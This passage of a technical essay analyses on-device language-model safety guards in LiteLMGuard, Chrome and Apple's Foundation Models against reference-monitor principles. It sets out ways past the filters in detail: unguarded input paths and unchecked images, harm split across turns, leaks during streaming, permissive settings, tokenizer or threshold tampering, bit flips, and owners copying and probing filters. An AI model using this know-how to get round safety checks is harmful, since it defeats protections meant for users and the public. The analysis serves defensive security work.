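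The scenario involves two attackers. The first tampers with the chat model's weights, and the guard works well here because it is a separate classifier that the tampering doesn't affect. The second is the phone's owner. Nakka and colleagues rely on the owner to keep using the guarded app even with bad intentions, but someone who could find and install an unfiltered model could presumably install another chat app too.

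Their paper lists several limitations, including the size of the dataset, the need for a phone that can run the classifier, and the guard's inability to keep learning. It does not discuss tampering with the guard. The test app had a setting to turn the guard off, which the researchers needed for their baseline, and their results for the guard assume that the user leaves it on.

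## Complete mediation: is every use of the model checked?

LiteLMGuard checks what a person types into one Android chat app. A model that comes with a browser or an operating system has many more callers, and complete mediation requires checking them all. Since a reference here is one run of the model, the check must also cover everything the model reads during that run, including text that the user never typed or saw.

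### How text, images and sound reach the model

| Path | Who can put something on it |
|---|---|
| Chat box | The person using the device |
| System interface for apps and web pages | The developer of any app or page that uses the model |
| Opening instructions for a session | The same developer, before the user has typed anything |
| Earlier turns | Everyone who contributed to the conversation, and the model itself |
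| Retrieved documents | The authors of web pages, emails and PDFs |
| Tool results | Whoever controls the server or program that the tool queries |
| Images and recordings | Whoever made the picture or the sound |
| Developer and test interfaces | The vendor's engineers, and anyone else who can open them |

Documents and tools matter most to an outside attacker who can supply only text. *Rotten Apples*, by researchers at RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, uses the example of an iPhone app that feeds emails, web pages and PDFs to the phone's built-in model. Anyone who can email the user can put text in front of that model. Tools can also bring in text from a remote server. In a forum thread titled *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the developer of a snooker app describes giving the model a tool that searches the developer's own server for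 facts about players. Someone who could change a player's record on that server could also put text in front of the model.

Test interfaces are easy to overlook because customers rarely use them. A configuration file from Chromium (2024), the open-source project behind Chrome, lets the browser run a few fixed prompts after it downloads its model and look for an expected phrase in each reply. Chromium also has a validation service that runs prepared test requests on the model. Its *Optimization Guide* lists an internal browser page for the on-device model. Engineers need these interfaces, but each is a route to the model, so each needs either a check or a good reason for not having one.

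Copying the weights into another program avoids all of these paths, though that mostly concerns the owner-attacker.

### Why one unchecked path is enough

Suppose a model has six paths, and a guard on five of them stops 94 percent of the harmful requests it checks, the rate LiteLMGuard achieved on prompts from outside its dataset. If harmful requests were spread evenly across all six paths, the guard would stop about 78 percent of them. That would be a respectable result against accidents, but attackers choose their path. Once they find the unguarded one, they can send every request along it, and improving the guard from 94 to 99 percent on the other five would not stop any of those requests.

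Which gaps matter depends on who can reach them. An attacker who writes a hostile web page can't open an internal browser page on someone else's laptop, so an unchecked test interface on that page is useless to them, though it may be very useful to the laptop's owner. A gap in the checks on retrieved documents would be enough for the attacker.

An output check can partly make up for a missing input check if every answer has to pass through it. But by the time the check runs, the model has already run on the forbidden prompt, and if it can call tools, it may have used them to act on the prompt before finishing its answer. The output filter may also have to recognise a harmful answer without seeing the prompt.

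The best place for a guard is therefore the model's own entry point, because every call passes through it. LiteLMGuard sits in the chat app, which is enough as long as no other app can call the model. A second app would need its own guard. Chrome and Apple both put their checks in a layer shared by many callers, and both allow exceptions.

### One request through Chrome's checks

Chrome's public files are detailed enough for a reader to follow a request from start to finish. The main file (Chromium, 2023) defines the text safety settings that each feature can have. Google supplies the values separately, so the numbers below are invented.

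Imagine a Chrome feature that drafts replies to messages on web pages. The user selects a message and types "say no politely". The feature puts the message and the instruction into separate fields of a request, and Chrome then takes these steps:

1. *Request check.* A template turns fields of the request into text, and a safety model scores that text in several categories, such as toxicity, sexual content and health. Chrome filters the request if any score reaches the threshold for its category. A toxicity score of 0.62 would pass with a threshold of 0.7 and fail with one of 0.6. Chrome can also require the text to be in a permitted language.
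2. *Generation.* Chrome builds the model's prompt from the same request, using different templates, and the model writes an answer.
3. *Raw output check.* Chrome checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it.
4. *Response check.* A parser sorts the answer into fields that the feature can use. Chrome checks the result and can include the original request as context.

The response check can catch answers that look harmless without the question, such as "Yes, about twenty." The raw output check can miss them because its only input is the answer.

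Some callers don't get all of these checks. Chrome's *Prompt API* lets web pages send their own prompts to the on-device model. Its code (Chromium, 2024, in a 2025 revision) runs the request check and the raw output check but never calls the response check, so no check on this path compares the answer with the question. This may be because web pages receive free text, which has no fields to parse.

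If the checker can't run, the same Chrome code stops the request with an error, as Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of fail-safe defaults would require. Chrome also keeps the input while the check runs and then gives the model a copy of it, so a web page has no obvious way to replace a harmless prompt with a harmful one after the check starts.

### Which tokens Chrome checks, and when

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. Waiting for the final check would spoil this, so Chrome can also check partial output. One setting gives the minimum number of tokens before the first check, and another gives the interval between checks. With a minimum of 20, an interval of 10 and an answer of 57 tokens, the checks would go like this:

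| Tokens written | What Chrome checks | What the caller has if every check passes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | nothing yet | nothing |
| 20 | tokens 1–20 | tokens 1–20 |
| 29 | nothing new | tokens 1–20 |
| 30 | tokens 1–30 | tokens 1–30 |
| 40 | tokens 1–40 | tokens 1–40 |
| 50 | tokens 1–50 | tokens 1–50 |
| 57 (end) | tokens 1–57 | the whole answer |

Each check in the Prompt API's code starts again from the first token. This makes sense because ten tokens from the middle of an answer would mean little by themselves, but it adds work. The safety model reads 197 tokens to check a 57-token answer. With an interval of 1 and the same minimum, it would read 1,520.

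Chromium checks the complete answer separately, even if the last partial check has just passed. *Do a separate safety eval for complete response*, a note on a change to the code, explains that the thresholds for complete answers may be different, so passing a partial check is not necessarily enough.

Partial checks can let the beginning of a harmful passage through. If the passage starts at token 36, the check at token 40 covers only its first five tokens and may well pass. The check at token 50 catches the passage and Chrome cancels the answer, but the web page already has tokens 1 to 40. Shortening the interval wouldn't solve this, because the safety model would pass the opening words one at a time until the harm became recognisable. A longer interval gives the safety model more text to judge but makes the display jerkier.

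If a feature has no settings for partial output, Chrome holds back the whole answer until it is complete and has passed its check. A developer who forgets these settings gets a slower feature, but its output is still checked.

Chrome normally cancels an answer when a check finds the text unsafe, but with one optional setting it withholds the text and lets the model continue. It releases the text if a later check passes, and cancels only if the complete answer is still unsafe. This helps when a sentence looks unsafe until it is finished, since "First, kill the" may turn out to be about a background process.

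### Settings that make the checks conditional

Chrome once had a single global setting for whether text safety checks were required. Chromium's *Allow text safety requirement to be configurable per feature* records the move to a separate setting for each feature. The comment beside the current setting in Chromium's file reads "Whether text safety can be skipped for this feature, if not configured."

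The comment implies that a feature with no safety settings can't run unless somebody has marked it as exempt. This is a sound arrangement, because forgetting to configure the checks stops the feature from running, and an auditor who had the settings' values could list every exemption. The public definitions show that Chrome can skip the check for a feature, but they don't include those values, so we can't tell from them whether Chrome skips the check for any feature today.

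A feature can also have text safety configured without its prompts getting a content check. A request check can cover language only, in which case Chrome tests whether the text is in a permitted language and ignores what it is about. Presumably Chrome checks language because a safety model that has seen little Finnish can't be relied on to judge Finnish. But if the list of permitted languages is empty, any language is allowed, and if the required level of confidence is zero or missing, Chrome ignores the language result. The file format also allows an empty list of request checks.

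Thresholds differ between features too, and this is easier to defend. A feature that explains medical leaflets needs looser health thresholds than one that names groups of browser tabs. In Anderson's terms this is policy, and mediation is still complete as long as callers can't choose which feature they count as. If a web page could label its requests as coming from the most permissive feature, any page could use that feature's thresholds. This is one reason Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a foolproof way to identify the source of each request.

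Finally, a feature can specify a server check as a fallback. The check's only setting sets where in the request Chrome looks for the address of the web page the user was on, which presumably goes to the server along with the text. With a server check, attackers can't copy the safety model and practise on it on their own computers, and Google can count their attempts. But the text then leaves the device, which many people choose a local model to avoid, and the check can't work offline. The program that waits for the server's result and acts on it also remains on the user's machine.

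Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* advise filtering model output "where possible". That is reasonable for a browser with many different features, but it falls short of complete mediation.

### Apple's single interface

Apple builds a model of about 3 billion parameters into its operating systems. The model serves both Apple's own writing tools and other developers' apps, according to Apple's developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025). Apple has trained guardrails that cover the model's input and output. Input includes developers' instructions, prompts and tool calls. The presenters don't specify whether "tool calls" includes the data a tool returns, which an outsider might have written.

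Researchers at RSAC examined this arrangement from outside. As far as they could tell, apps can't access the readable weights and have to use the operating system's interface, which contains both filters in a single layer. If the input filter finds something unsafe, the model never runs. If the output filter does, the call fails and the app gets no answer. They knew of no way to prompt the model without going through the filters.

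This closely resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's protected subsystem, with one entry point and nothing useful to gain by bypassing it. But the evidence for this is limited, because the researchers had few official details and, as with Anderson's tiger teams, their failure to find a way in doesn't prove that none exists.

App developers can also relax the filters with Apple's permission. Apple's reference page for the model, *SystemLanguageModel*, describes guardrails as a parameter that a developer sets when creating an instance of the model. One option, permissive content transformations, is meant for apps that summarise or rewrite existing text. Apple introduced it during testing, after makers of news apps complained that the guardrails rejected ordinary political stories. In the thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple engineer recommends the option to "turn the guardrails off"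 for material such as news articles, and refers developers to an article on when this is appropriate.

Taken literally, the engineer's advice contradicts the researchers' account. The filters may still run under this option but apply a looser policy, as its name suggests, or they may not run at all, as the engineer's words suggest. Only the second would be a gap in mediation, though the two may look the same in practice. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, the developer of a news app reported that guardrail errors had stopped but the model itself still often refused. An Apple support engineer replied that an app can't always tell such a refusal from an answer. With the option on, then, much of the protection comes from the model's training, a defence that quantization can weaken.

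The permissive option covers only plain text. When an app asks the model to fill in a fixed structure, which Apple calls guided generation, the default guardrails apply again. The snooker developer discovered this when users asked about the player Judd Trump. The model gave a factual answer in plain text, but the guardrails blocked the same question when the app asked for structured output. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, another developer mentions the same restriction and describes requests that began to fail around the release of version 26.5. Whether a prompt gets through can therefore depend on the format of the answer and, it seems, on the operating system version. Apple's larger server model has no guardrails parameter, according to a post in the *Foundation Models* section of the forum.

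Oddly, the developer of an app decides how strictly the guard will treat that app, by setting one argument in a line of code, whereas in an access matrix a program can't set its own permissions. A malicious developer will choose the permissive option. Someone who writes a hostile web page can't choose it, but may benefit when an honest developer does, because Apple offers the option for summarising, which is when a stranger's text is most likely to reach the model.

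### Checking one thing and running another

A guard that no caller can avoid may still check different text from what the model receives. Chrome's two sets of templates make this possible. In the reply-drafting example, the template for the request check might include the user's instruction but leave out the message from the web page. Chrome would then run the check every time, but never on the part that a stranger wrote. Ordinary testing might not catch the mistake, because the check would run and usually pass, correctly.

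Length limits can have a similar effect. Chrome cuts off prompts beyond a maximum number of tokens. If a long piece of bad advice ends with "explain why all of this is wrong", the guard may check the whole text and allow it, while the model receives a shortened version without that instruction.

Images and audio create a wider gap. The Prompt API accepts both if the installed model can handle them. In the Chromium code, Chrome converts the input to a string for the request check but gives the model the original images and recordings. The model may therefore read words in a photographed page when the request check has no image to examine. The output check still applies, but it has to catch anything the request check misses in this way.

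The output filter can also read different text from what the user sees. The researchers at RSAC got past Apple's filters in 76 of 100 tests by exploiting a difference between how software stores text and how a screen displays it. They went through the interface, with the filters in place throughout. Apple fixed the weakness in iOS and macOS 26.4 in March 2026.

The remedy is to run the guard on the final input, after all templates and length limits have been applied, and to have it check everything the model will receive. For text, this mostly takes care. To check images and sound, the guard would have to interpret them itself, which would make it larger and so harder to verify.

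### Harm spread over several messages

The Prompt API keeps a session open, and the model reads the whole conversation each time it replies, but Chrome's request check gets only the new input. Someone could ask for a polite letter from a bank, then ask for it to mention an urgent problem with the customer's account, and then ask for a line requesting "the usual details". Each message is ordinary, but together they produce a fraudulent letter. This is a failure of complete mediation, because the request check covers only part of what the model reads. Here too the output check may catch the fraud, since the finished letter appears in a single output.

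A session's opening prompts are checked even less. A web page can start a session with instructions and sample exchanges, and in the same revision of the code, Chrome sends these to the model without a request check. Chrome may have changed this since. The answers still go through the output check, so it isn't clear how much a page's author would gain, but the request check by itself is not complete.

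When a conversation grows too long for the model, Chrome drops the oldest messages and replays the rest on a fresh copy of the opening session, without running the request check again. Each replayed message passed once, so Chrome is relying on old results for a combination it never checked as a whole. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about reusing earlier results concerned permissions that had since been withdrawn. In a conversation, removing some messages can also change the meaning of those that remain.

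The same difficulty can arise within a single document. A safety model in a recorder app ran out of memory on texts of more than about 8,000 tokens. Chromium's *recorder*, another note on a code change, describes the fix, which was to split long texts into pieces and check each piece separately. Two pieces that are harmless on their own can form a harmful text together, and a split in the wrong place can hide what a sentence means.

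Rechecking the full conversation at every turn should add little delay. Leaving aside the model's replies, a guard that reads each of ten 200-token messages once processes 2,000 tokens in total. If it rereads the whole conversation so far at each turn, the total is 11,000. The recorder's developers measured about 2 seconds for a text of 11,000 tokens on a test device. If the time grows roughly in proportion to length, the checks would take a fifth of a second per turn on average. Even the last check, at 2,000 tokens, is far below the length that caused memory trouble. The bigger drawback is that a false alarm about one early message might keep blocking everything after it.

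If an attacker splits a request across separate sessions, a guard with no memory of earlier sessions can't connect the parts. A table of permissions has a similar limitation. It can keep a contractor from reading a flight plan, but not from working out the destination from ten files the contractor is allowed to read.

### The price of an exemption

Under Anderson's rule, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards. Some of Chrome's exceptions can do this fairly easily. If a feature sends only fixed prompts, like those that test a newly downloaded model, an examiner can read them all and confirm that they are harmless. A feature that skipped the check and accepted text from web pages would be far harder to approve, because the examiner would have to show that no page could use it to get what the check would block. The templates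 that prepare text for the checks and the code that opens a session are also part of the mechanism.

If Apple's permissive option really does turn the filters off, a news app that uses it decides alone which articles reach the model and what happens to the answers, so the app has to act as the reference monitor for those requests. Apple more or less accepts this when it tells developers that they are responsible for safety in their own apps. But few news apps are small enough to test completely, and probably few of their developers realise they are maintaining part of a security mechanism. GCOS III had only one exempt program, a supervisor already too large for anyone to verify, while an iPhone could have as many as there are apps that choose the option.

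## Tamper resistance against outsiders on shared hardware and storage

A guard that checks every prompt is still useless if an attacker can change how it works. On a phone, the guard shares its processor, memory and storage with the guarded model and with apps from many developers. Protecting it is easier when the phone's owner wants the guard to work, installs updates and leaves the security settings alone. The attacker then has to get in through a document, an app or a model file.

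### What must stay unaltered

The guard's weights are the obvious target, but other parts are easier to change and matter just as much.

| Part | What an attacker gains by changing it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The guard passes prompts of the attacker's choice, such as any that contain a secret phrase |
| Thresholds and word lists | The guard stops blocking, or blocks so much that people switch it off |
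| Tokenizer | The guard reads different words from those in the prompt |
| Code that calls the guard | The app skips the check or ignores the result |
| Update channel | The attacker can replace everything above |

An attacker can disable a prompt filter by changing a single number. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a design for a fast guard that runs locally, combines a classifier with a decision threshold that the developer picks to suit the app. Suppose a classifier's scores run from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes the threshold from 0.7 to 1.1. The guard will still score every prompt correctly but will never block one.

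The *tokenizer* turns text into the numbers that a model takes as input. If somebody swaps the entries for "poison" and "pancakes", even a guard with perfect weights will approve a request for a poison recipe, because it receives the numbers for "pancakes" instead.

### From the boot code to the app sandbox

*Apple Platform Security* (Apple, 2026) describes the protections on Apple's devices. None of them was designed specifically for guards, but a guard that Apple builds into the operating system benefits from all of them.

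*Secure boot* begins with code that the factory builds into the chip and nobody can change afterwards. This code checks the digital signature on the first software it loads, to confirm that it came from Apple and hasn't changed. That software checks the next piece, and so on up to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and hardware. An attacker who takes over a phone therefore can't install an altered kernel that survives a restart. But secure boot runs these checks only at startup, so it doesn't detect what happens later.

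The *signed system volume* extends the check to the operating system's files. It relies on *hashes*, short numbers computed from data so that any change to the data gives a different number. On a disk with four blocks of data, for example, the system hashes each block, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results to get a single root hash, which Apple signs. Changing one byte in the third block changes that block's hash, the hash of the last pair and the root. The device checks the root at startup and checks each block when a program reads it, withholding the data if the block doesn't match. So someone who edited a guard's word list on this part of the disk would stop the device from reading the list, but couldn't get it to use the edited version.

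Once the kernel is running, the memory hardware blocks writes over it. Newer Apple chips also run a small program, more privileged than the kernel, that protects the tables recording which memory each program may use. Apple designed this protection to hold even against an attacker who can already write to the kernel's memory.

The *app sandbox* protects against malicious app developers. On an iPhone, each third-party app gets its own folder and can't read or change another app's files. Macs are less strict because Apple sandboxes apps from its own store but also lets people run unsigned software from elsewhere. macOS still shields system files from ordinary apps, so a filter that comes with the operating system is safer than one that comes with a third-party chat app.

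Sandboxes protect files, and separate *processes* protect programs while they run. A process is a running program with its own memory, which other processes can't normally read or change. The guard needs this protection because the phone copies its weights from storage into memory before using them, and the seal on the disk doesn't cover the copy.

Signed updates protect the update channel, but an old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature. In a *rollback* attack, someone reinstalls the old version to bring the flaw back. Reinstalling version 26.3 on an iPhone, for example, would presumably restore the weakness that let the RSAC researchers past Apple's filters. To prevent rollback, before installing an update, an Apple device sends Apple's server the hashes of the new software, its chip's unique number and a single-use random value. The server signs only versions that Apple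 still permits, and the signature works only on that device.

There are two exceptions to this. A Mac set to "Reduced Security" accepts older signed versions, but to choose that setting somebody has to hold down the power button and restart the Mac in recovery mode, which malware can't do. Apple also issues small security patches, mainly for the browser and system libraries, that users can remove. If a vendor fixed a flaw in its guard with one of these, removing the patch would bring the flaw back.

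### Apple's AI disk images

Apple stores its on-device models, and at least one guard, in sealed disk images called *cryptexes*. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) examines the startup log of a Mac running macOS 15.5. The Mac loaded 23 of these images, totaling 7.2 gigabytes. Judging by their names, one held a version of the 3-billion-parameter language model, another a safety guardrail for language, and a third a guardrail for generated code.

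For each image, the log records the same steps:

1. macOS validates the image against its signed manifest, a list of what the image should contain.
2. It starts attaching the image to the file system.
3. It determines that it must check the image's root hash, and does so.
4. It finishes attaching the image, and programs can then use the files.

All 23 took 0.78 seconds. Reading 7.2 gigabytes in that time would require more than 9 gigabytes a second, which is faster than most laptop drives can read. So macOS presumably checks only the root hash at startup and checks the rest of the data as programs read it, as it does for the system volume.

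macOS attaches the images to the Data volume, the writable part of the disk that also holds the user's files. The system volume's seal doesn't cover the Data volume, so the images need their own seals. If an outsider altered a guardrail image there, the seal check would fail, and macOS should then refuse to attach the image.

That refusal can leave the model ready to run without its guardrail, if the guardrail image fails its check and the model's image passes. Seals can show that each image is genuine, but they can't make a program use both. The code that connects the model to the guardrail therefore has to refuse every request until the guardrail is available again, as Chrome's code does when its checker can't run.

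Apple's arrangement has also changed. The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?* lists 28 images for macOS 26.2, which still include the guardrail for generated code but not the one for language. Apple was clearly still filtering language, because developers were complaining about the filters in version 26 and the RSAC researchers were working out how to get past them. It may have moved the guard into another image or into the operating system, and either could protect it equally well. But the best-documented example of a sealed guard for general prompts comes from 2025, and it isn't clear where its successor is stored.

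### A guard inside an ordinary app

LiteLMGuard has none of this separation, because the guard and the model it guards belong to the same Android app. Android's sandbox, like Apple's, keeps other apps out, but nothing separates the parts of a single app from each other.

Suppose the chat app can open PDFs, and a bug in its PDF reader lets a malicious file run code inside the app with all the app's permissions. That code can raise the guard's threshold, overwrite the guard's weights in memory, or skip the guard and call the model directly. The PDF's author was an outsider who could only supply text, but a bug unrelated to language models has given them control of the guard.

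Moving the guard to its own process helps only if the model moves too:

| Arrangement | What an attacker who takes over the app can do |
|---|---|
| Guard and model inside the app | Change the guard, skip it or run the model directly |
| Guard in its own process, model inside the app | Ignore the guard and run the model directly |
| Guard and model each in their own process, and only the guard can call the model | Send prompts to the guard, like anyone else |

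The last arrangement is the protected subsystem that Saltzer and Schroeder described. On Apple's systems, a developer could build something like it with an *extension*, a small program that comes with an app but runs in its own memory and has its own folder. The app and the extension communicate through the operating system. However, Apple also lets apps from one developer share a folder, so a flaw in one app could expose guard settings that another keeps there.

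Separate processes use some extra memory and add a short messaging delay, but neither should matter much for text. Many developers will still put everything in one process because it is simpler. They may also download the weights after installation to keep the app small. The app's signature doesn't cover weights downloaded this way, so the developer has to check them separately.

### Flipped bits

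Processes and sandboxes control which programs may write to which memory, but a bit can change without any program writing to it. Radiation or worn-out hardware occasionally flips a bit, and a malicious program can sometimes flip bits in another program's memory, in an attack called *Rowhammer*. The operating system has no forbidden access to block, because the attacker uses only its own memory.

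In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that this can damage a trained model on a shared graphics card. They flipped bits in the 16-bit weights of five image-recognition models belonging to another program, and a single flip could lower accuracy by 56 to 80 percent. They had switched off *error-correcting memory*, which stores extra bits to repair small errors.

Error correction alone is no longer a complete defence. OSG (2026), which runs a shared pool of research computers, summarised guidance from the chipmaker NVIDIA on a later attack, GPUThor. The attack overwhelmed the error correction on several workstation cards, and the researchers used it to gain full control of the computer. NVIDIA recommends combining error correction with strict limits on the memory a graphics card can reach, and reviewing who shares the card. According to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer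 attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, another team tested 25 cards with GDDR6 memory and found most vulnerable, but could not compromise cards with newer types of memory.

These results come from graphics cards in desktop computers and workstations. Phones use a different kind of memory, although Lin and colleagues cite earlier Rowhammer attacks on it too. It is reasonable to treat the danger to a phone's guard as real but unmeasured.

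#### Does quantization make it worse?

Researchers disagree about whether model weights stored in fewer bits are more resistant to bit flips. *TFL* (2026), which presents a bit-flip attack, describes 8-bit weights as harder to damage than 16-bit ones because they can take only a narrow range of values. *BitFlipScope* (2025), which presents a way to locate the damage, argues that each flip matters more when a weight has fewer bits.

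The earlier 4-bit example shows why both can be right. A weight of 0.10 was stored as position 8 on a scale from −0.30 to 0.45. Whichever bit flips, the position stays between 0 and 15, so the weight stays between −0.30 and 0.45. In the usual 16-bit format, one flipped bit can turn 0.10 into about 6,500. But the quantized file also stores a step size for each group of weights. If a flipped bit doubles the step size from 0.05 to 0.10, nearly every weight in the group changes.

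*Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) measured how many weights a flipped bit affects by altering stored bits in software. One flipped bit changed a single weight in an unquantized layer of Llama-3-8B and 70 weights in the AWQ version. In two more compact formats, which rebuild the weights from a stored starting number, the simulated damage reached 7.3 million and 16.8 million weights. So quantization limits how much a flipped bit can change any one weight, but it can cause that bit to change many weights.

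#### Rare failures and quiet ones

Most random bit flips have little effect on a language model's accuracy. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, introduced single errors into three 16-bit language models across thirteen tasks, and the loss of accuracy never went much above 5 percentage points. In longer answers, errors in the weights did more harm than errors in a calculation, because the model keeps using a damaged weight for every word.

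However, averages can hide rare, severe failures. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped about 3 bits in every 10,000 in an 8-bit model with 125 million parameters. The model collapsed in 26 of 500 trials and stayed close to normal in most of the others. They traced some of the collapses and could reproduce each one by flipping a single bit. The affected weights multiplied an internal signal with a value of about 6, while neighbouring signals mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same error had about thirty times its usual effect.

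Small models may be at greater risk. *SANAI* (2026) protects 8-bit models by storing error-correcting codes in their weights, which takes no extra memory. All the language models it covers failed at every error rate without this protection. Even with it, the two smallest got sharply worse at an error rate that didn't affect the larger ones. This is discouraging for guards because LiteLMGuard's classifier is about an eighth the size of the model Liu and Chen tested. But the classifier doesn't need quantizing, and none of these studies tested a guard.

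Damage that makes a guard slightly worse at spotting one kind of attack may go unnoticed, whereas damage that makes it block everything or nothing will probably attract attention. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) found a similarly subtle effect in models that use tools. They compared normal runs with runs in which two random bits of one weight had flipped, 6,814 in all. On average, the faults hardly changed how often hostile text in a document or message took control of the model. But when they took one fault that had let an attack through and tested it more widely, the attacks' success rate rose from 31 to 43 percent, and from 57 to 92 percent in a set of tasks involving the chat program Slack. The model did its ordinary work as well as before, so an ordinary quality test would have missed the problem. The researchers chose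 this fault because it was harmful, so the result shows that such faults are possible but is little evidence of how common they are.

The program that runs a small guard can partly protect it with little computation by regularly hashing the 60 megabytes of weights in memory, comparing the result with the signed value, and reloading the guard if they differ. This would catch subtle damage as well as damage that makes the guard fail completely, though not until the next check. Doing the same for a guard with a billion parameters would take much longer and use more of the battery.

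### Sharing the accelerator

Many phones have an *NPU*, a processor for running neural networks, and apps and system features take turns using it. *FlexServe* (2026), a system for protecting language models on phones, reports that existing phones always leave the NPU in the ordinary part of the system, outside the enclave. According to *TZ-LLM* (2025), this is partly because ordinary apps also need the NPU, and moving its control software into the enclave would harm speed and security.

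If a guard runs on the NPU, the software that controls the NPU, called a *driver*, has to keep the guard's data separate from other apps' data. A flaw in the driver might let another app change the guard's weights or its verdict. The driver and the software inside the NPU therefore become part of the trusted computing base. Apple protects the software inside its supporting processors by loading it into reserved memory at startup and locking that memory against changes. This stops an attacker from replacing the software, but not from exploiting a bug in it.

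A small guard could run on the main processor instead of the NPU. The guarded model can still use the NPU, because a fault there would affect its answers but not the guard's verdict on the prompt.

### Loading a doctored model

Nakka and colleagues count on a separate guard to keep working when the downloaded model is malicious. This assumes that the doctored file affects only the model, but it could affect more than that in several ways.

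Some model file formats can contain code that runs when an app opens the file. Even a file that contains only data can exploit a bug in the program that reads it. Chromium's security guidelines point out that developers usually write these programs in languages that don't prevent memory errors, and that models are complicated files. Downloaded models often come with their own tokenizer and prompt template. If the app lets the guard use the model's tokenizer, or reads the guard's threshold from the model's folder, an attacker can change the guard without running any code.

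The guidelines recommend that a trusted process restrict an untrusted model to a permitted set of operations as it runs. For a guard, this means opening the downloaded model file in a sandboxed process that cannot access the guard's files or memory, accepting only formats that contain no code, and taking none of the guard's settings from the download. A bundled app that opens the file in the same process as the guard lacks this isolation, and such apps are the most likely to let people try models from the internet.

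Chrome's guidelines are less strict about models that arrive through its own updater, treating them as being as safe as Chrome's other code if the updater can verify where they came from. This is sensible for tampering during delivery, but a signature identifies who published a model, not who influenced its training data. The same limit applies to the guard's own weights. If somebody planted a trap door in them before the vendor signed them, the seals and signatures will protect it along with the rest of the weights.

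### Which outsiders can the guard withstand?

An attacker who writes a hostile document or web page has the least chance of altering a guard, provided the software that reads the document runs in a different process from the guard. But the attacker may not need to alter it. Under Chromium's guidelines, developers should assume that anyone who controls part of a model's input can control all of its output, and should never use a model to make untrusted data safe. A guard is a model that reads untrusted text and classifies it as safe or unsafe, so by these guidelines developers can't rely on it even if no one can tamper with it.

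The developer of a malicious app is a stronger opponent. Sandboxes, seals and separate processes should keep the app away from a guard built into the operating system, as long as the kernel has no exploitable flaw and Rowhammer doesn't work on the phone's memory. Kernels do have flaws. CyberGuy's *AI helped researchers bypass Apple M5 defenses* describes a series of them that gave a program already running on a new Mac far more power than it should have had, despite hardware Apple had added to prevent such attacks. Somebody can also trick the owner into making a mistake, and Apple says its protections aren't designed for such choices.

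A guard can resist tampering by the publisher of a doctored model if the model runs in a sandbox and shares no settings with the guard, but it can't stop someone who has the vendor's signing key or an employee who can slip a change into a signed update. Anderson also relied on careful hiring to deal with the danger from such employees.

The guard can resist tampering by most outsiders, but only by relying on a lot of trusted code: the startup code, the kernel, the drivers, the software that checks the seals, the program that calls the guard, and the vendor's update servers. A modern phone's kernel alone is far bigger than GCOS III, which Anderson thought too large to verify. Nobody has shown all this code to be correct. In practice, the guard's safety depends on vendors finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them, which is the strategy Anderson wanted the reference monitor to replace.

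## When the attacker owns the device

The seals, sandboxes and signed updates that protect a filter from a malicious app all work on the owner's behalf. The owner decides which apps to install, when to update and, on many machines, whether to leave the protections on. If the filter is meant to restrain the owner, the attacker makes all those decisions. Anderson assumed that the attacker could not get at the hardware, but an attacker who owns the device can work on it for as long as they like.

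An owner's control depends on the device. The owner of an ordinary laptop is usually also its administrator, and can install any software or replace the operating system. On an iPhone, Apple keeps the highest level of control, so an owner who wants to change the system's files must first *jailbreak* the phone, which means using a flaw to remove Apple's restrictions. But an owner can defeat a guard in several ways without changing anything on the phone.

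### What an owner can do

| What the owner does | Does the phone's software have to change? | What it gets around |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the guard's weights, thresholds and word lists | No | Any secrecy about how the guard decides |
| Tests prompts on a copy of the guard | No | Any limit on the number of attempts |
| Runs the model's weights in another program | No | Complete mediation |
| Skips the call to the guard | Yes | Complete mediation |
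| Alters the guard | Yes | Tamper resistance |
| Shares the result | No | The work everyone else would have had to do |

Seals and signatures detect changes, so they don't stop an owner who only reads and copies. For *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple devices and system images. Many were small models for jobs such as sorting text messages or predicting when to finish charging a battery. The researchers could read the weights directly in 368 of the files. Next to one text message filter, they found a readable settings file that included the filter's threshold, 0.85. Quantization didn't hide the weights, because a weight stored in 8 bits is as easy to read as one stored in 32.

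They also examined 855 models in a compiled format that standard desktop tools can't open, and converted 155 of them into one the tools could load and run. Once they had the files, they didn't need the phone for any of this.

Rewriting a model was harder than reading one. On a virtual iPhone, Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in a model that helps decide what the phone suggests, which reversed its prediction for seven of eight test inputs. The seal on the system volume was the only check they found on the weights when the model loaded. They had to jailbreak the device to suspend that seal, and a restart restored the original file. They say an attacker with full administrative rights on an otherwise unmodified iPhone could read every model but could not rewrite the sealed ones.

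Skipping the guard may be much easier in a third-party app. LiteLMGuard's test app had a switch to skip the guard, and Nakka and colleagues have published the code, so an owner could also build a version without it.

An owner with a copy of the filter can also practise attacks on it without limit. Agyemang and colleagues ran 82,085 predictions on copies of Apple's models. In one test, they inserted invisible characters into 20 text messages that the filter had classified correctly, and its classification changed for 13 of them.

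Some simple arithmetic shows why unlimited attempts matter. LiteLMGuard missed 6 percent of harmful prompts from outside its dataset. Suppose an owner keeps rewording one forbidden request, and each version has an independent 6 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of *k* versions passes is then:

1 − 0.94^*k*

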